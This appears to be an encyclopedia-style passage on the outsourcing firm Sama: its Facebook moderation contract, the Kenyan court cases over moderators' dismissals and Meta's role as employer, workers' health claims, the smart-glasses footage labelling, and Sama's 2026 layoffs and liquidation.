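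Crider was right that Majorel would take over the work, so the moderators' jobs continued to exist with another employer. Meta apparently still needed moderators in Nairobi, and Sama never claimed otherwise, saying only that it no longer wanted to supply them.

Foxglove's claim about Meta's motive is harder to establish than its claim about the new supplier. If Majorel paid half as much, Meta could have switched to save money. Meta also kept Sama as its labelling contractor, so it was not trying to cut all ties with a company that had brought it bad publicity. And Crider's statement gave no details of the organising that allegedly provoked the decision.

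In March 2023 Foxglove offered stronger evidence of hostility to the Sama moderators themselves. A recruiter for Majorel had told an applicant in writing that the company would not accept candidates from Sama: "it's a strict no". Refusing all the experienced people available is easier to explain by a wish to keep out workers with a history of organising than by a wish to save money. However, the message does not show who gave the instruction, and it concerns hiring after the contract had ended. Meta denied any part in its suppliers' recruitment.

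### What Gonzalez said in August 2023

Seven months after the announcement, Gonzalez told the BBC that she would not take the Facebook contract again. *CEO regrets her firm took on Facebook moderation work after staff 'traumatised'* (Ambrose, 2023) covered the interview for the Guardian on 16 August, and MyJoyOnline republished the BBC's report. Gonzalez said she regretted the "opportunity" and "energy" that the contract had taken from the core business, and did not give harm to moderators as a reason. When the BBC asked whether she believed employees who said the work had harmed them, she declined to answer because of the continuing litigation. She also did not say whether moderation can harm people in general, describing it only as a new field that needs research and funding.

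Gonzalez said moderation had never made up more than 4% of Sama's business. If she meant revenue, the $3.9 million contract implies that Sama earned at least $97.5 million in 2022. If she meant staff, the figure is too low, as is the 3% in the announcement, because 200 moderators would have been a larger share of a company with little more than 3,000 employees. Either way, such a small part of the business would probably not take much of an executive's energy unless it caused unusual trouble. By August 2023 it had brought Sama lawsuits and critical press coverage in several countries. Her answer therefore suggests that the controversy helped make the work uneconomic, although she did not say so directly.

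She defended the original decision to take the contract, saying that moderation was necessary to protect users and that African teams understood local languages better than people elsewhere could. She later told Axios that Sama's African teams had supported taking on both the Meta and the OpenAI work, but that it had been tougher than expected.

Gonzalez also told the BBC that moderators' pay had started at around 90,000 shillings a month (about $630 at the time), which she compared to the pay of nurses and bank officers. This is higher than other evidence indicates. A contract from April 2021, filed in the moderators' case, offered a foreign recruit 60,000 shillings before tax. The later rise of 20,000 would bring that to 80,000, and Kenyan staff did not receive the foreign recruits' allowance. Gonzalez may have included bonuses or benefits. She said she had done moderation work herself,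 but when the BBC asked whether she would do it for that salary, she replied that it was not her job.

Gonzalez said Sama now had a policy of refusing work that involved moderating harmful content. She considered the OpenAI text labelling another form of moderation and said Sama would not do it again. Sama would also refuse AI work that supported "weapons of mass destruction or police surveillance". To enforce these limits, it had set up an Ethics Guild of employees from different departments and countries, which could turn down projects.

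In January, Sama chose its work by type of technology and blamed the economy for the change. By August, it was also choosing by the content its employees would have to see. Under the January strategy of concentrating on computer vision, Sama could still label violent or sexual images, as it had begun to do in its pilot for OpenAI. The August policy rules that out, but it would allow Sama to label harmless text, which falls outside the January strategy.

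## Lawsuits, the loss of Meta's remaining work and liquidation

On 17 March 2023, two weeks before their last day at Sama, 43 Facebook moderators asked Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court to stop their dismissal. They sued two Meta companies, Sama, and Majorel, which was taking over the work. Motaung's case about working conditions was already before the same court. Both cases were still at the preliminary stage in September 2024, and the second remained unresolved in April 2026, when Sama lost its remaining work for Meta.

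### The suit over the redundancies

Under Kenyan employment law, redundancy means dismissal through no fault of the employee, because the employer no longer needs the work. The moderators argued their redundancy was a sham, since Meta still needed moderators and was hiring them through Majorel. They believed Sama and Meta were retaliating for Motaung's lawsuit.

They also said that Sama had not followed the legal procedure. Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court recorded their complaints that Sama had not consulted them, had not served the 30 days' notice required by statute, and would pay them only if they signed a promise not to disparage the company. Sama had announced the redundancies 80 days before the final leaving date, but the moderators said that the January documents were really termination letters, which Sama had issued before any consultation could take place.

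They also alleged that Majorel had blacklisted former Sama staff and that Meta had told it to do so. The written refusal from Majorel's recruiter suggested that there was a blacklist. Majorel told the court that it did not support discrimination.

Some of the petitioners were refugees. Those from Ethiopia said they would be in particular danger at home because, during the civil war, they had removed posts by warlords and propagandists who now wanted revenge.

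Counts of the petitioners conflict partly because their number grew. Another 133 moderators joined in April 2023, bringing the total to 176, and Kenya's Court of Appeal later listed 184. The news agency AP reported about 185 in September 2024, but in April 2026 AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* gave the number as "some 200". The petitioners said 260 moderators were dismissed, which would mean about 70% of them joined the case.

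### Whether a Kenyan court could try Meta

Meta first argued in both cases that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company. On 6 February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case, but left open whether the court had power over Meta. Motaung had needed the court's permission to serve legal papers on companies abroad and had not obtained it, and Gakeri gave him the chance to correct the mistake. *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023), by the legal news service JURIST, overstated the decision by reporting it as a ruling that Meta could be sued.

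The dismissed moderators obtained that permission at the start of their case. On 20 March 2023, after hearing only their side, Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi allowed them to serve Meta abroad and temporarily stopped the redundancies. On 20 April he rejected Meta's objections. He held that this was an employment dispute and that it did not matter whether the alleged violations had happened in a physical or a virtual space in Kenya. He left the disputed facts for trial and extended the temporary orders. Because he was going on leave, he passed the moderators' request for longer-lasting orders to another judge.

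### The finding that Meta was the main employer

That judge, Byram Ongaya, ruled on 2 June 2023 that the moderators had met both conditions for an order protecting them until the trial. The conditions were that they would probably win on the evidence so far, and that without the order they would suffer harm that money could not repair.

Ongaya relied on the Employment Act, which counts an employer's agents, managers and foremen as employers too. Because Meta owned the moderation work, he found that it was the moderators' principal employer and that Sama was a secondary employer acting as its agent. This removed the basis for the redundancies, because Meta still had work for moderators even if Sama had left content moderation. Ongaya also noted that Sama had given inconsistent reasons for the redundancies, citing both a change of strategy and the loss of Meta's business.

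He found that the harm would be irreparable because the work was inherently hazardous, and moderators sent home might get no proper treatment there. Those who left Kenya would also struggle to pursue the case. His orders were to last until the end of the case. They:

- barred Meta and Sama from carrying out the redundancies or worsening the moderators' terms;
- extended any contracts due to expire;
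- barred Meta from giving the work to Majorel or anyone else unless the existing moderators kept their jobs;
- barred Meta and Majorel from rejecting qualified applicants because they had worked at Sama;
- required Meta and Sama to provide medical, psychiatric and psychological care in place of "wellness counselling";
- required them to put foreign moderators' immigration papers in order.

Foxglove (2023) believed the ruling was the first of its kind in the world. It argued that if Facebook was legally responsible for its moderators, it was also responsible for the union-busting, the psychological harm and the dismissals. Social media companies outsource most moderation, so the same argument could have consequences well beyond Kenya. However, Ongaya had made his finding on written evidence, before any trial.

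### The contempt ruling

Ongaya had encouraged Meta and the moderators to negotiate, but their talks collapsed in October 2023, according to The Standard's *Court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings*. The moderators also accused Meta of contempt of court for failing to pay them. JURIST's *Kenya judge dismisses contempt of court charges against Meta* (2023) reports that more than 180 of them wanted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to pay 10 million shillings a day. Split among 180 people, that is about 55,000 shillings each per day, nearly the monthly salary of 60,000 in the 2021 contract filed in the case, so most of the sum would have been a penalty rather than wages.

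In December 2023 Nderi found that Meta had used lawful measures to deal with the moderators' situation and was not in contempt. He did not decide whether the redundancies were lawful. Foxglove's Martha Dark said the June ruling remained the most important one, and that Meta could "no longer hide behind outsourcers", as DW's *Kenya* reported.

### The Court of Appeal's two judgments

The June ruling lasted another nine months. On 20 September 2024 the same three appeal judges gave two judgments, one for the moderators and one for the companies.

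In the first, the judges dismissed Meta's appeals against the rulings of February and April 2023. Meta's objection depended on disputed facts, such as whether it did virtual business in Kenya, whether the violations had happened there and whether it had employed the moderators. The judges said only a full hearing could settle these. They also upheld Nderi's extension of the temporary orders.

The second judgment decided three appeals against Ongaya's ruling (Kenya Law, *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others*, 2024). The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts* reports that the judges set his orders aside because he had "impermissibly and dangerously delved" into contested questions of fact and law, and had in effect written a final judgment at a preliminary stage. Muthoni (2024), in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*,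 adds that the judges thought it unfair to make such orders without a time limit and before hearing the companies' side. Sama had submitted sworn evidence to Ongaya, so the judges were presumably objecting to the lack of a trial.

In both judgments, the reason was that no trial had yet tested whether Meta employed the moderators. Meta's denial was therefore not enough to get it out of the case, and the moderators could not rely on a finding that it was their employer. They kept their right to sue Meta in Kenya but lost the orders that had protected their jobs.

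The "186 others" at the end of both judgments' titles refers to all the respondents, the parties opposing an appeal, who include Sama in the first case and Meta in the second. The titles therefore do not mean that 187 moderators won a final judgment. Neither judgment awarded compensation, and in April 2026 AP described the moderators' case as ongoing.

According to a petition described by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Kenya's president announced on 9 December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. The petitioners were 35 technology workers who asked a court to stop the National Assembly from considering a bill that they said favoured technology companies over workers. They also said the majority leader had confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw investment unless the bill passed.

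### Medical evidence and compensation

Some of the evidence about moderators' health comes from their sworn statements in the redundancy case. Mahlet Yilma Lemma said she had to handle 500 to 1,000 items a day, or one every 29 to 58 seconds over eight hours. Her instructions were to watch the first and last 15 seconds of a video. In October 2021 a consultant psychiatrist diagnosed her with insomnia related to her changing hours of sleep and recommended day shifts. She said that Sama made no substantial change. She blamed both the shift work and the content, but the diagnosis supports her complaint about shift work more directly.

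Another moderator, who reviewed posts about the war in Ethiopia, said she stood up and screamed the first time she saw a killing on live video. A colleague reported her reaction, and a team leader sent her to a counsellor. She said the counsellors mostly nodded and listened, and that the company's medical insurance barely covered real treatment. She reported chronic migraine and insomnia.

Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000* (2026), an article in an e-commerce newsletter, mentions a 2024 civil lawsuit alleging severe PTSD, depression and anxiety among 140 former Sama moderators. People who sue over their health are more likely to be ill than their colleagues, so the figure does not give a rate of illness for all moderators. But 140 is more than half the number of people Sama dismissed in 2023, by the petitioners' count. If the diagnoses are correct,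 serious illness was common even if nobody outside the lawsuit was affected.

Another 30 former moderators have since sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One of them, identified only as MAE, accused the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing anyone who did not obey.

The table compares this claim with two reports of the amount sought in the redundancy case. The amounts per person and the currency conversions, at about 130 shillings to the dollar, are calculations.

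| Claim | Claimants | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy case, according to The Citizen | 186 | 5.58 billion shillings ($43 million), plus a year's gross salary each | 30 million shillings ($230,000) |
| Redundancy case, according to AP | 185 | $1.6 billion | $8.6 million |
| Claim by 30 former moderators | 30 | 3.6 billion shillings ($28 million) | 120 million shillings ($920,000) |

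The Citizen's figure consists of 10 million shillings for unfair labour practices and 20 million for violations of rights. A year's salary would add only about one million shillings per person, so it does not explain why AP's total is nearly 40 times as large. The Citizen's figure is easier to check because it is itemised. Even this smaller amount would cost Sama about 11 times the value of its 2022 moderation contract.

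### The footage from Meta's smart glasses

Sama employees were still exposed to disturbing material after the company left content moderation. Sama had kept its contract to label data for training Meta's AI, and the work came to include footage recorded by Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses.

In February 2026, workers told Swedish newspapers that their job involved watching people use the toilet and have sex. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026) reports that they also saw women undressing and bank card details. Their accounts led to an inquiry by the UK's data protection regulator, a privacy investigation in Kenya and a class action in the United States challenging Meta's claim that its smart glasses were "designed for privacy".

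This work was data annotation, not content moderation, and it may have complied with Gonzalez's 2023 policy against moderating harmful content, since a recording of someone in their bathroom is not necessarily harmful in that sense. The distress comes from intruding on a person who may not know that a stranger is watching.

The smart-glasses work exposed a weakness in Sama's plan to make itself safer by concentrating on computer vision. The risk to annotators depends on where the images come from. Street scenes for self-driving cars are mostly harmless, but a camera that people wear at home records whatever they do there, so computer vision work can be as intrusive as text labelling or moderation. But the accounts of the footage do not mention killings or child abuse, so they do not suggest that the new work was as harmful as moderating Facebook.

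### Why Meta ended the contract

Meta paused its work with Sama in March 2026, according to Shopifreaks, and then ended it. On 16 April Sama announced that it would make 1,108 employees in Nairobi redundant. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that most of them worked on the Meta programme. Sama had employed a little over 3,000 people in Kenya the year before, so the cuts affected roughly a third of its workforce there. The cuts were more than four times as large as the 2023 moderation redundancies.

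There are several explanations for Meta's decision:

- **Meta** told the BBC that it had ended the partnership because Sama did not meet its standards.
- **Sama** said Meta had never notified it of any failure, and defended the quality of its work. It had tried to keep the contract.
- **A Kenyan workers' organisation** said the real reason was that workers had spoken out about the footage.
- **Equidem**, a labour rights group, argued in Equidem's *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* that Meta was evading accountability after years of scrutiny by the courts.

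Equidem's explanation fits the timing least well. Meta kept Sama as a labelling contractor through four years of litigation, including nearly 19 months after the Court of Appeal confirmed that the cases against Meta could continue. But it ended the contract less than two months after the workers' accounts of the smart-glasses footage appeared. Ending the contract also did not remove Meta from the cases.

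Meta's explanation and the workers' organisation's could both be true. If the standard Meta meant was confidentiality, the workers had broken it by speaking to journalists, and Meta would have been punishing Sama for what its staff disclosed. If Meta was unhappy with the quality of the labelling, or with how Sama protected the footage, it is strange that Sama had heard no complaint. Meta did not directly address the allegation of retaliation.

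Annpeace Alwala, the Sama vice-president who had given evidence in the moderators' case, said that changes to client programmes were standard in the industry. In a statement reported in Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*, Sama said that its teams received living wages, full medical benefits and on-site counselling from licensed practitioners.

WeeTracker reports that staff had six days' notice. Sama said it issued the notices under section 40 of the Employment Act, which covers redundancy, and TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* describes the timetable as consistent with Kenyan labour law. But in 2023 the moderators had argued that the law required 30 days' notice. If they were right, six days would be lawful only if Sama had given earlier notice or the law allowed it to pay staff for the missing time.

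### The liquidation

Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* on 9 November 2026 that Sama was winding down its operations and liquidating its assets, which means selling them to pay its debts before it closes. TIME had seen a letter from Sama to its creditors.

Sama attributes its liquidation to the lawsuits, and they are plausibly part of the cause. The company had been defending itself in court since 2022, against claims far larger than the contract behind them. But there is no report that a court had ordered it to pay damages. Sama had also lost its Meta labelling work less than seven months before TIME's report, and a company that loses so much business at once may fail even without being sued.

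After the news, Nabiswa reported in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers were still seeking accountability for what they called exploitative conditions. The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation that follows the technology industry, called for compensation, investigations of the companies and stricter regulation of outsourcing. Ngugi (2026) wrote in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that the organisation objects to the present system because it leaves workers to pursue a contractor, while the company that benefits from their work can say it never employed them.
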